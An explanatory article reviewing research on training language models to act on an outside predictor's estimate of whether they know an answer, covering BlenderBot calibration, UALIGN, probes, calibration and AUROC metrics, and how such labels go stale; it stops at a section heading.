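# Training language models to act on outside predictions of what they know

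## What does it mean to train a model on outside claims about its own competence?

A language model writes by predicting what text should come next. Its writing is fluent whether or not it has learned the right answer, so a wrong reply often reads like a correct one. One remedy is to add a second system that estimates whether the model can answer a given question. Developers give the model this estimate along with the question and train it to act on it by answering plainly, hedging, declining or correcting itself.

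Suppose someone asks a chatbot who won the 1938 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. If the question comes with the words "you know this", the desired reply is "Richard Kuhn", with no hedging. If it comes with "you do not know this", the desired reply is "I don't know" or, if the designers prefer a guess, "I'm not sure, but it may have been Richard Kuhn". The question and the facts stored in the model are the same in both cases, and the added words contain no information about who won.

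### The three parts

The *predictor* is a separate model or small classifier that estimates whether the language model knows the answer, or has answered correctly. The *competence label* is that estimate as given to the language model, in the form of a special symbol, a number or a sentence. The *answering model* is the language model whose reply depends on the label. A false "known" label tends to produce a wrong answer that somebody can catch. When the label is "unknown" but the model does have the answer, the model may only refuse, and then nobody learns that it had the answer.

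Let x be the question, y an answer and l the label. An ordinary model defines p(y | x), a probability for every possible answer given the question. The answering model defines p(y | x, l), so changing l can change its probabilities even when x stays the same. In the Nobel example, p("Richard Kuhn" | x, known) and p("I don't know" | x, unknown) should both be high.

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, built an early system of this kind, in which a predictor's estimate sets how sure the chatbot BlenderBot sounds. Xue, Mi and colleagues (2024), in *UALIGN*, use almost the same notation as above. Their two predictors take only the question as input. One outputs a confidence score c, and the other outputs an entropy e, which measures how widely the model's answers to that question vary in meaning. The answering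 model then draws y given x, c and e. They describe their work as the first to use such estimates explicitly in aligning a language model. The BlenderBot system had already fed a predictor's output to a trained chatbot, but it mainly adjusted the tone of the answers, so the new step in *UALIGN* seems to be rewarding correct answers given the estimates.

Seen from outside, predictor and answering model together still turn a question into a distribution over answers. If q(l | x) is the chance that the predictor issues label l, the combined system gives

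p(y | x) = Σ q(l | x) · p(y | x, l), summed over the labels l.

A single model could in principle learn the same mapping, since a predictor that reads only the question adds nothing the answering model could not learn with enough training. In practice, the predictor adds information from a record of past performance (Mielke and colleagues trained theirs on 50,000 questions with graded replies). Separating the predictor from the answering model also lets an experimenter set l by hand, keep x fixed and see what changes.

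Training a predictor of what a model knows requires a definition of "know." Xue and colleagues sample ten answers to each question and count the question as known if at least one is right. Their confidence score is the fraction that are right, so a question the model gets right once in ten tries is "known" with a confidence of 10%. Another laboratory might count a single attempt and could give the same model and question the opposite label, and neither laboratory would be wrong.

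Three related methods are easy to confuse with this one. In self-assessment, the model supplies its own estimate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), for example, uses a prompt that asks the model whether it knows the answer and accepts only "Yes" or "No". In abstention training, the model learns to refuse certain questions and receives no label when in use. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) uses the model's own token probabilities to guide this training. A filter withholds finished answers that score too low, without changing how the model writes them.

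### How the training works

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Here each example would pair a question and its label with the reply the developers want, and training makes the model more likely to give that reply. When all ten sampled answers to a question are wrong, Xue and colleagues replace the reference answer with an apology and an admission of ignorance.

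In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies instead of copying examples, a rule or another model scores each reply, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a scoring rule with an adjustable threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15, a wrong answer scores −0.85 and a refusal scores zero. If the chance of being right is p, answering scores p − 0.85 on average, so it is better than refusing only when p exceeds 85%. Xue and colleagues use another model to score replies. Given the question, the answer and the two estimates, that model judges whether the answer is correct. The total reward also subtracts a penalty for straying far from the original model.

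That penalty probably also helps keep the labels accurate, because it keeps the answering model near its starting point. The predictor learned from the answering model as it was before this training, and both kinds of training change that model, so teaching it to use the labels may make them less accurate.

### Two ways a predictor can be good

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a predictor marks ten questions "70%" and the model gets seven of them right, those labels are calibrated. The usual summary, expected calibration error, is the average gap between forecast and result across groups of predictions, weighted by group size. For example, suppose a predictor marks 50 questions 90% and another 50 questions 30%. If the model gets 40 of the first group right (80%) and 20 of the second (40%), each group is off by 10 percentage points and the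 error is 0.10.

*AUROC* measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.4. There are four pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and the correct answer has the higher score in all but one (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75.

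Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking, or the reverse. If a model is right 60% of the time, a predictor that marks every question "60%" is perfectly calibrated but can't separate the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. A predictor that gives 0.51 to every correct answer and 0.50 to every wrong one ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated. In one experiment, Terven and colleagues rescaled the raw scores of the open model Qwen3-14B without changing their order. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, fell from 0.314 to 0.189, while the AUROC stayed at 0.779.

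The usefulness of a label with only two values depends mostly on the predictor's ranking and the choice of cut-off. A numerical label also needs to be calibrated, though training can partly compensate if it is not. If answers labelled "90%" are right only 60% of the time throughout training, the answering model can learn to hedge when it sees "90%". But the label cannot help it distinguish between cases that the predictor labels the same.

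### A claim about the world and a claim about the model

"Richard Kuhn won the prize" is a claim about the world, so its truth doesn't depend on which model is told it, and a model that has read about the prize can compare the claim with what it read. "You know who won the prize" is about a particular model, so it may be true of one system and false of another, and it can stop being true after further training. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) describes a common measure for each kind of claim. P(True) is the estimated probability that a proposed answer is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the estimated probability that the model can answer the question at all, before it has proposed an answer. The paper also cautions that predicting whether an answer will be correct does not establish that the model recognises what it does and does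 not know.

Many competence labels may contain little information specific to the model they describe. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B to predict whether it would answer questions from a broad multiple-choice test correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, an unrelated model trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that, on full test sets, small classifiers that use a model's own internal activity had little or no advantage over classifiers that use other models' activity. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran (2026) found that the link between 20 leading models' stated confidence and their performance collapsed when the analysis excluded items on which all the models agreed.

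The evidence behind "you do not know this" may only be that models tend to get similar questions wrong. This is still useful, because hard questions are hard for most models and a hedge is appropriate whatever the reason. But a label based on general difficulty will be wrong where the answering model is unusual, for example because it was trained on specialist material that the predictor's record does not cover.

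The two kinds of claim also differ in how easily a model could check them. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of 103,939 graded replies to users who push back, found that models conceded firmly established facts only 1.3% of the time. On logic puzzles, they adopted the user's wrong answer more often when refuting it took more clues. A competence label would be hard to check, because the model would have to answer repeatedly and grade itself without an answer key. The study therefore suggests that a model would put up little resistance to a label, but only by analogy, since the users in the study pressed particular answers and said nothing about what the model knew.

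### Why separate prediction from behaviour?

A separate predictor is practical because developers can test it alone, against graded answers, and replace it when a better one appears. To allow for this, Mielke and colleagues collected human judgements of the chatbot's replies under all three of their confidence settings, although evaluating their own system required only the setting that the predictor chose. Others could then improve the predictor without retraining the chatbot or paying for new judgements. Replacing the predictor is safe only if the new labels mean what the old ones meant, because an answering model that has learned to discount an overconfident predictor will also discount an accurate replacement.

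Honesty is another reason to use outside labels. A model trained to announce "I know this" makes a claim about itself that it may be unable to verify. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that such statements mainly signal readiness to stand behind an answer and are a weaker indication of whether it is right. An outside label lets the model respond to the claim without making it. Responsibility for the claim stays with the predictor, where people can audit it. This arrangement has a smaller drawback than one might expect, since the results of Xiao and colleagues suggest that an outside predictor loses little by lacking access to the model.

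In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, on wrong answers as well as right ones. They also proved, assuming that confidence and correctness rise together, that in an overconfident model the change that most improves accuracy works against the change that most improves calibration. Rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately cut calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching the accuracy of ordinary training. Because one model produced both the reasoning and the confidence, these results support separate training signals but support a separate predictor only indirectly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) suggests instead that accuracy and calibration may reinforce each other. In its experiments, a variant that applied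 the calibration training only to the analysis and confidence parts of each reply was noticeably worse calibrated than joint training.

One drawback of this training is that the answering model may follow a label that is wrong. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) stopped nine open models at the end of their reasoning, added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", and let them continue. The sentences carried no information about the question, but the models called an outside tool more often after doubt than after confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. Only 42% of the changed decisions suited what the model could do unaided, 2 points better than changing decisions at random. Without an inserted sentence, the models already tended to call the tool slightly more often on problems they would fail, but the changes caused by the sentences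 made little use of that ability. These models had not been trained to follow such signals. Training that rewards following them would presumably increase the effect, and the quality of the decisions would then depend almost entirely on the quality of the label.

Models can also fail by ignoring the signal. In *Resisting Correction*, Cataneo (2026) gave the chat model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct an outside confidence figure of 25% for its answers to school mathematics problems. The model reported 65% confidence on average when asked in ordinary conversation, but 25% when ordered to report the figure. Repeating the number on command shows that the model can read the signal, but is weak evidence that it would act on it. The result also comes from one small model that had no training in using such figures.

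Few experiments test the full arrangement directly. Xue and colleagues trained their answering model on the predictors' output. Mielke and colleagues trained theirs on symbols that recorded how confident the original chatbot's replies sounded, and used the predictor to choose the symbol only once the chatbot was in use. Saxena and Upadhyay and Cataneo gave signals to models that had not been trained to use them. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) comes close with a test in which a model is given the probability that its candidate answer is correct and then asked whether it will give the answer or abstain. Much of the other evidence is indirect and comes from models trained with control tokens, which are special symbols tied to some property of the output, and from metadata conditioning, in which training texts are labeled with facts such as their source or quality.

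## How can a separate predictor tell what a model knows, and how often is it right?

A predictor learns from a record of how the answering model did on past questions. Developers ask the model questions with known answers, grade its replies, and train the predictor to predict those grades. They use this method because nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it knows a fact such as who won a prize.

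### Turning answers into targets

*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) samples ten answers to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer or is close enough to it in both wording and meaning. The predictor is trained to predict the share of wrong answers, which is equivalent to predicting the share of correct ones.

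Suppose a model answers the question about the 1938 Nobel Prize in Chemistry ten times. It writes "Richard Kuhn" four times, "Adolf Butenandt" three times, "Otto Hahn" twice and "Walter Haworth" once. Kuhn is correct, so the share correct is 0.4. A predictor that outputs a probability p can learn directly from this share by minimising −[0.4 log p + 0.6 log(1 − p)], which is lowest at p = 0.4.

A label with only two values also needs a cut-off. This question counts as "known" under Xue and colleagues' rule of one right answer in ten, but as "unknown" under a rule that requires six. Many developers skip the sampling and grade only the model's most likely answer. That answer would probably be "Richard Kuhn" here, so the target would be "correct" for a question the model gets wrong six times in ten. Miftakhova and Zaytsev found that replacing such single-answer targets with the share of sampled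 answers that were right raised AUROC from 0.732 to 0.780 for the model Gemma-4-E2B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The gain for Qwen3.5-9B on the same test was smaller, from 0.852 to 0.857.

The loose cut-off, at least one right answer in ten, also gives unstable labels. A model with a 10% chance of being right will meet it about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so repeating the test could easily reverse the label. On multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing meets the one-in-ten cut-off 94% of the time and the six-in-ten cut-off about 2% of the time. A loose cut-off may suit someone who wants to find facts that further training could bring out, but a strict one is needed when the label is used to let the model answer without hedging.

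Labels are least stable in the middle of the range. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), 98.9% of "unknown" labels stayed the same on a fresh set of samples, but only 59.6% of the labels for weakly known facts did. A single sample was enough to flag unknown facts. Its "unknown" flags agreed with an eight-sample reference 91–97% of the time, compared with 71–88% for calling every fact unknown. Distinguishing firmly known facts from weakly known ones took at least four samples.

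Targets also depend on the conditions under which the model answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs its layers four times for each token (a word or piece of a word). With a limit of 224 tokens per reply, 60.6% of its answers to school mathematics problems were marked correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the replies that gave a readable answer were correct. Many of the original answers had been marked wrong only because the model reached the token limit.

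### Three kinds of predictor

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest probe computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w and b are learned from graded examples, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training the probe does not change the answering model.

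A probe can work before or after the model answers. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's probe reads only the prompt and learns which tokens to weight most. Its AUROC was 0.857 for Qwen3.5-9B on SQuAD but 0.655 for the older Llama-2-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) mainly read the hidden state after the answer is complete, and add a few trainable vectors to the model's input. On TriviaQA, this raised AUROC for Qwen3-8B from 0.762 to 0.856. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B on medical exam questions, the same method reached only 0.519, barely above guessing.

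Another kind of predictor is a fine-tuned copy of the answering model. Xiao and colleagues trained such copies on about 10,000 questions, each followed by "yes" or "no" depending on whether the original model had answered correctly. The copy is given the question without the answer, and its probability of writing "yes" is the predicted chance that the original model answers correctly. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, a copy of Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.756 with a calibration error of 0.036.

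Accuracy is a poor measure of these predictors. Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU correctly, so a predictor that always predicted a correct answer would be right about 78% of the time. Xiao and colleagues report accuracies no better than that for question-only predictions about Llama. Only the AUROCs, near 0.75, show that the predictors learned something about individual questions.

A third approach is to train a separate model on records of whether past answers were correct. Xiao and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, giving it the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote it. For answers by Llama3.1-8B, it reached an AUROC of 0.890, against 0.857 for a predictor trained on Llama3.1-8B's record alone. It reached 0.876 for Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training records. For Llama3-70B's answers, the shared predictor had an AUROC of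 0.849 and a calibration error of 0.025, compared with 0.584 and 0.200 for Llama3-70B's own untrained judgement.

| Predictor | What it reads | Answering model and test | AUROC | Calibration error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B, SQuAD | 0.857 | – | Miftakhova and Zaytsev |
| Probe | Prompt | Llama-2-7B, HotpotQA | 0.655 | – | Miftakhova and Zaytsev |
| Probe | Question and answer | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.856 | – | Mrykhin and Malykh |
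| Probe | Question and answer | Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 0.838 | – | Mrykhin and Malykh |
| Fine-tuned copy | Question | Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 0.756 | 0.036 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Fine-tuned copy | Question | Llama3-70B, MMLU | 0.747 | 0.028 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Different model (Qwen2.5-72B) | Question | Llama3-70B, MMLU | 0.753 | 0.028 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Different model (Qwen3-8B, eight records) | Question and answer | Llama3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.890 | 0.023 | Xiao and colleagues |
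| Different model (Qwen3-8B, eight records) | Question and answer | Gemma3-27B, MMLU | 0.865 | 0.029 | Xiao and colleagues |

The rows come from different tests and inputs, so the three methods can't be ranked from them. Predictors clearly do better when they see the answer. Every figure comes from questions like those in the predictor's training set, and predictors do worse on unfamiliar material.

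As a rough calculation, suppose a model answers 780 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the predictor's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.75 and a cut-off midway between the curves, the predictor labels about 600 questions "known", and 88% of those labels are right. It labels about 400 "unknown", and only 38% of those labels are right. At an AUROC of 0.89, accuracy rises to 94% for "known" labels and 54% for "unknown" labels. A stricter cut-off for "unknown" would make those labels more reliable but produce more false "known" labels. When a model is usually right, a predictor of typical quality therefore gives many false "unknown" labels, and a model that refused every question labeled "unknown" would lose many correct answers.

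### Does a model have private information about what it knows?

A separate model can sometimes judge a model's answers better than the model itself can. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge both their own and each other's answers. On Llama's answers, Qwen reached an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 for Llama. Qwen also judged its own answers better than Llama did, with an AUROC of 0.838 compared with 0.784.

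Qwen has the advantage because it answers more questions correctly, not because it has some insight into Llama. It gets 83.5% of MMLU right, so it can more often recognize that Llama's answer is wrong. When the researchers hid the answers, the gap nearly closed, with Qwen scoring 0.753 and Llama 0.747 at predicting Llama's success from the question alone. Llama should have scored higher than Qwen on this test if it had a useful private sense of what it knows. Models may have a slight advantage in predicting their own success. In the three pairs of models for which the paper gives question-only AUROCs in every direction, self-prediction averages between 0.005 and 0.013 higher than cross-prediction, but a difference that small could be noise.

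*Masked by Consensus* offers a reason why any private signal would be hard to detect. Pairs of models in the study were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A probe on one model's hidden states can therefore predict another model's success by detecting its own model's success. The researchers then tested their probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, probes on a model's own hidden states beat probes on other models' states in all nine combinations of model and dataset, though the lead on TriviaQA was only about 0.02 to 0.03 in AUROC. In mathematics they had no lead. The factual advantage grew in the deeper layers, as one would expect if it reflects whether a particular memory lookup succeeded.

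Tests of other kinds of self-prediction also mostly find that models have no special advantage in predicting themselves. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, but the other model predicted those effects equally well after the same training. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24, compared with 0.28 for their predictions about "capable AI agents in general". The paper also estimated that only about 4% of the measurable variation in success across academic subjects was specific to one model, which leaves very little for self-knowledge to add at the subject level.

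Experiments on hidden states seem to suggest otherwise. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B forms a representation of confidence at the line break just after its answer, before it is asked to rate its confidence. When they replaced the hidden state at that position with one from a low-confidence reply, stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The representation also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain.

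In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) then showed the model its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct. The model endorsed 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, a probe at the same line break predicted which ones the model would endorse with an AUROC of 0.958, while the best combination of stated confidence and other visible signals reached 0.715. When the model went on to change a wrong answer, the probe predicted somewhat better than chance whether the new answer would be right (0.614), but the visible signals did not (0.475).

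The two sets of results are compatible because they make different comparisons. The Kumaran experiments found more information in a model's hidden states than in its own statements. Xiao and colleagues compared a model's self-prediction with prediction by another model, which did about as well. A model's statements can leave out much of what its hidden states contain, while another capable model can recover most of it from the question and answer. Mrykhin and Malykh found signs of both effects. Probes generally did best on answers from the model they were built on, but the best probe for any given model's answers was usually the one built on the largest model.

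The 0.958 figure also measures agreement with the model's verdict, which may be wrong. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated correctness from the model's verdict by collecting right answers that a model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. Probes trained to detect correctness often scored the endorsed wrong answers higher than the rejected right ones. Even a probe trained without any information about the model's judgement followed that judgement in all eight tests that moved it between mathematics and film trivia. Lu chose these conflicts deliberately, so the results do not show how common they are in ordinary use. But the results suggest that such a probe may wrongly label an answer "known" when the model is confidently wrong, which is when an outside check would be most valuable.

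### Hard questions and wrong answers

A predictor can have a high AUROC without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard question ten times and gets one right. A predictor scores every answer to the easy question 1 and every answer to the hard question 0. Its AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question, because all answers to the same question get the same score.

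Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

AUROC (pooled) = λ · AUROC (within questions) + (1 − λ) · AUROC (between questions)

Here λ is the fraction of right–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. The example has 100 right–wrong pairs, 18 of them within the same question, so λ is 0.18. The between-question AUROC is about 0.99, and 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.99 gives 0.9. Many studies collect only one answer per question, so λ is zero and the pooled figure doesn't measure how well the predictor tells apart right and wrong answers to the same question.

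The effect is large in practice. Bulut took 192,315 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored each one by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This score uses neither the text of the problem nor the reasoning, yet its AUROC was 0.873, within the range reported for published probes of hidden states. Bulut also rebuilt one of those probes, which reads the first four tokens of a smaller model's reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems, but among answers to the same problem it was 0.496, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

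Other 2026 results are less stark. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of token certainty on five reasoning models, and every measure was better at identifying questions a model tends to get right than at picking out its right answers to a given question. For GPT-OSS-20B, results on the second task were close to chance. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compared three detectors that score individual answers. HARP did noticeably worse on the TruthfulQA test when answers were compared only with others to the same question, but all three detectors held up much better on another dataset.

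The clearest evidence of a signal that distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question comes from Kirin, who used a probe to read hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, before the model had stated an answer. Across puzzles, token confidence and simple facts about the puzzle predicted success about as well as the probe did (0.681 against 0.683). In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. A simple word-based classifier reached 75% using the same 48 tokens, so the signal was also present in the text. On school mathematics, the probe reached 53%, which is too close to chance to be conclusive.

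How much this matters depends on what the label is for. A label used to decide whether a model answers or abstains is produced before there is an answer, and it can sensibly be based on the question's difficulty. A model that gets a question right one time in ten should usually decline to answer it. A predictor that takes only the question as input, like the two in *UALIGN*, can only estimate this difficulty. A label used to decide whether a model corrects a particular answer needs within-question accuracy, which a pooled AUROC of 0.85 is not enough to demonstrate.

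### How labels go stale

Further training of the answering model can make competence labels wrong, because the model may learn facts labeled "unknown" or forget facts labeled "known."

A predictor's labels can become outdated when fine-tuning makes a model forget facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracked 43 pairs of biological terms and identifiers that a model had right before fine-tuning. During training, the model began to get 24 of them wrong. A predictor that correctly labelled all 43 "known" beforehand would have been right about only 19 after those losses. Facts left out of the fine-tuning data were much more likely to be forgotten. Neither a fact's popularity nor how well the model had known it helped to predict whether it would be forgotten.

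Training a model on records of its own behaviour does not avoid the problem. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models this way, the models' predictions improved for the behaviour in the records, but the behaviour itself changed, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before the fine-tuning.

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to train a model to update its judgement of what it can answer as its knowledge changes. The method involves saving the model at several points during a knowledge update and grading its answers to the same questions at each point. A separate predictor could use this method only if its input also changed, because a predictor that reads only the question would get conflicting targets for the same input. Probes may have an advantage because they read the current model's hidden states. Kirin found that probes trained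 on Ouro-RLTT ranked candidate answers on two earlier versions of the model almost as well as probes built for those versions, with accuracy differing by at most 0.028.

Rescaling the predictor's scores takes less work but fixes less. When Xiao and colleagues moved a predictor to a new dataset, rescaling with 5% of the new records cut its calibration error from 0.105 to 0.031 and left its AUROC at 0.896. Rescaling could probably also correct for a general rise or fall in a model's accuracy after training, but it would not show which facts the model had gained or lost. To find those facts, developers have to ask the questions again, though the results in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* suggest that one sample per question would find most of the facts the model no longer knows.

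## Can a model learn to sound only as confident as a predictor says it should?

Teaching a model to change its tone on command is fairly easy, but choosing the right command is harder. The practice of leaving that choice to a predictor goes back to Mielke and colleagues, who worked with BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. BlenderBot was a leading chatbot in 2020 but is very weak by current standards. Answering from memory, it got only 4.8% of its test questions right on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia. The researchers used the version that people had rated most engaging, which must write at least 20 tokens per reply and so cannot just say "I don't know".

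### How the BlenderBot system works

To measure tone, the researchers first had human annotators sort 2,000 replies into those that admit ignorance (DK), express doubt (LO), sound confident (HI) or ignore the question. A classifier built on BERT, a small, older language model, then learned to predict these labels.

The predictor, which the paper calls a calibrator, takes BlenderBot's hidden states for a question and its reply and outputs the probability that the reply is correct. A program graded the calibrator's 50,000 training examples by checking whether each reply contained an accepted answer. Human annotators agreed with about 85% of the program's "correct" grades.

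The answering model is a copy of BlenderBot fine-tuned in two stages. For the first, the researchers took BlenderBot's replies to 25,000 questions and added a DK, LO or HI token to each question to match the tone of the reply. They discarded wrong and off-topic replies, which at BlenderBot's accuracy would leave only about 1,200 examples, and repeated some of the rest to keep a realistic mix of tones. The model then learned to produce each remaining reply from its question and token.

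After this stage, changing the token often changed the answer as well as the tone. When the token called for a confident reply, only 57% of BlenderBot's right answers stayed right. The second stage therefore adds BlenderBot's original reply and another token to the input. The new token is SAME if the original reply and the first-stage model's reply are both right, and DIFF if only one is. (The researchers discarded cases where both were wrong, because there are so many ways to be wrong.) The model learns to produce the first-stage model's reply. In use, the token is always SAME, and 88% of BlenderBot's right answers stay right in the confident setting. The researchers also left out the control token in 20% of second-stage training iterations. This practice, called label dropout, generally helps a model work without the label, but the researchers do not report its effect here.

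In the finished system, BlenderBot drafts a reply to a question and the predictor scores it. The answering model then rewrites the draft, using the HI token if the score is above 0.375 and the LO token if it is below. To find this threshold, the researchers tried values in steps of 0.025 on 1,000 test questions, which they left out of the final results, and kept the one that made confident replies right most often. The same search put the threshold for DK at zero, so the system never uses that token. In one example, BlenderBot stated that frogmouths, which are birds, are "a type of amphisbaenia that live in freshwater". The rewritten reply, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish," is still wrong but warns the reader that it may be.

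During training, the tokens indicated only tone. They carried no information about correctness because every reply in the first stage was right. The model could learn that HI calls for a confident tone, but not that HI means it probably knows the answer, or how often the predictor is mistaken. Only the 0.375 threshold connects the token to the chance of being right. The experiment therefore tested whether a model follows an instruction about tone, and reveals little about how a model weighs a claim about its own knowledge.

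### Fewer confident answers, more often right

When the predictor chose the tokens, the share of confident replies that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, but the number of confident replies fell steeply. Overall accuracy went from 4.8% to 5.1%, which was not a statistically significant change, as one would expect from a system designed to change only the tone. The first row below comes from Mielke and colleagues' table of how the tone of each reply changed, and the other rows are calculated from their percentages.

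| Out of 3,793 test questions | Original BlenderBot | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Confident replies | 1,062 (28%) | 72 (2%) |
| Confident and right | about 145 | 28 |
| Confident and wrong | about 917 | 44 |
| Right in any tone | about 182 | about 193 |

The system removed about 95% of the confident errors, but also about 80% of the confident right answers. Four in five of BlenderBot's right answers originally sounded confident, and afterwards only about one in seven did. A user who ignored every hedged reply would get fewer right answers from the new system than from the old one. The 38.9% figure is imprecise because it comes from 72 replies, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 28% to 50%. Some of the improvement may not need a predictor, because when the researchers used LO for every question, the few replies that still sounded confident were right 22.2% of the time.

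Even with the predictor, confident replies were wrong more often than right. A much higher threshold would have left almost no confident replies, because the predictor rated only 28 of the roughly 5,000 test replies as more likely right than wrong. Half of those were right. One reply that it gave a 73% chance of being right incorrectly named Anakin Skywalker as Darth Vader's son.

### What the predictor needs to see

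Mielke and colleagues also trained predictors on less information. One used only BlenderBot's hidden states for the question, so it could make its estimate before BlenderBot answered. Another, a fine-tuned BERT, used only the text. The calibration error was 0.018 for the full predictor, 0.006 for the question-only version and 0.016 for BERT. The researchers concluded that the question alone is almost enough to predict whether BlenderBot will be right.

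Calibration error is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a predictor that gave every question the same 4.8% chance would score almost perfectly on it. The paper also reports log loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 4.8% would score about 0.193. The full predictor scored 0.165, BERT 0.164 and the question-only version 0.180. BERT therefore did as well as the full predictor, but the question-only version improved on the constant guess by a little under half as much.

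The BERT result suggests that BlenderBot's hidden states added little to what the text already showed. This fits with what Xiao and colleagues found, that other models can predict a model's success about as well as the model itself can. The question-only result suggests that much of the signal comes from how hard the question is. For example, Mielke and colleagues found that questions beginning with "Who" or "Which" were especially hard for BlenderBot. A developer could therefore choose a tone before the model answers, but the prediction would be somewhat less accurate.

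### How current models compare

Current models answer far more questions correctly than BlenderBot did. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 answered 71% of TriviaQA questions correctly with 8 billion parameters and 87% with 70 billion. Because BlenderBot was usually wrong, its predictor had to identify the few right answers. A predictor for a model like Llama 3.1 could allow a confident tone most of the time and would have to identify the minority of wrong answers.

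Models still do not hedge reliably without help. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key reference removed. The models did not hedge in 75.3% of their wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but the wording predicted errors only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56.

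BlenderBot may have been less likely than the newer models to sound confident when it was wrong. Excluding off-topic replies and admissions of ignorance, only about 40% of its wrong answers sounded confident. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions, and Sadi and colleagues deliberately made half of theirs ambiguous. Still, unhedged answers from the newer models were right about 60% of the time, compared with 14% for BlenderBot. This is probably because the newer models have more knowledge, not because they hedge better, since their hedges were poorly placed.

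Larger commercial models have a related problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) scored how closely a model's expressed confidence matches the consistency of its answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly. On this scale, where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with prompts designed to improve their hedging. Newer models have since replaced both. The score does not measure accuracy, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has to sound certain to score well.

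### Later systems that set the wording from an estimate

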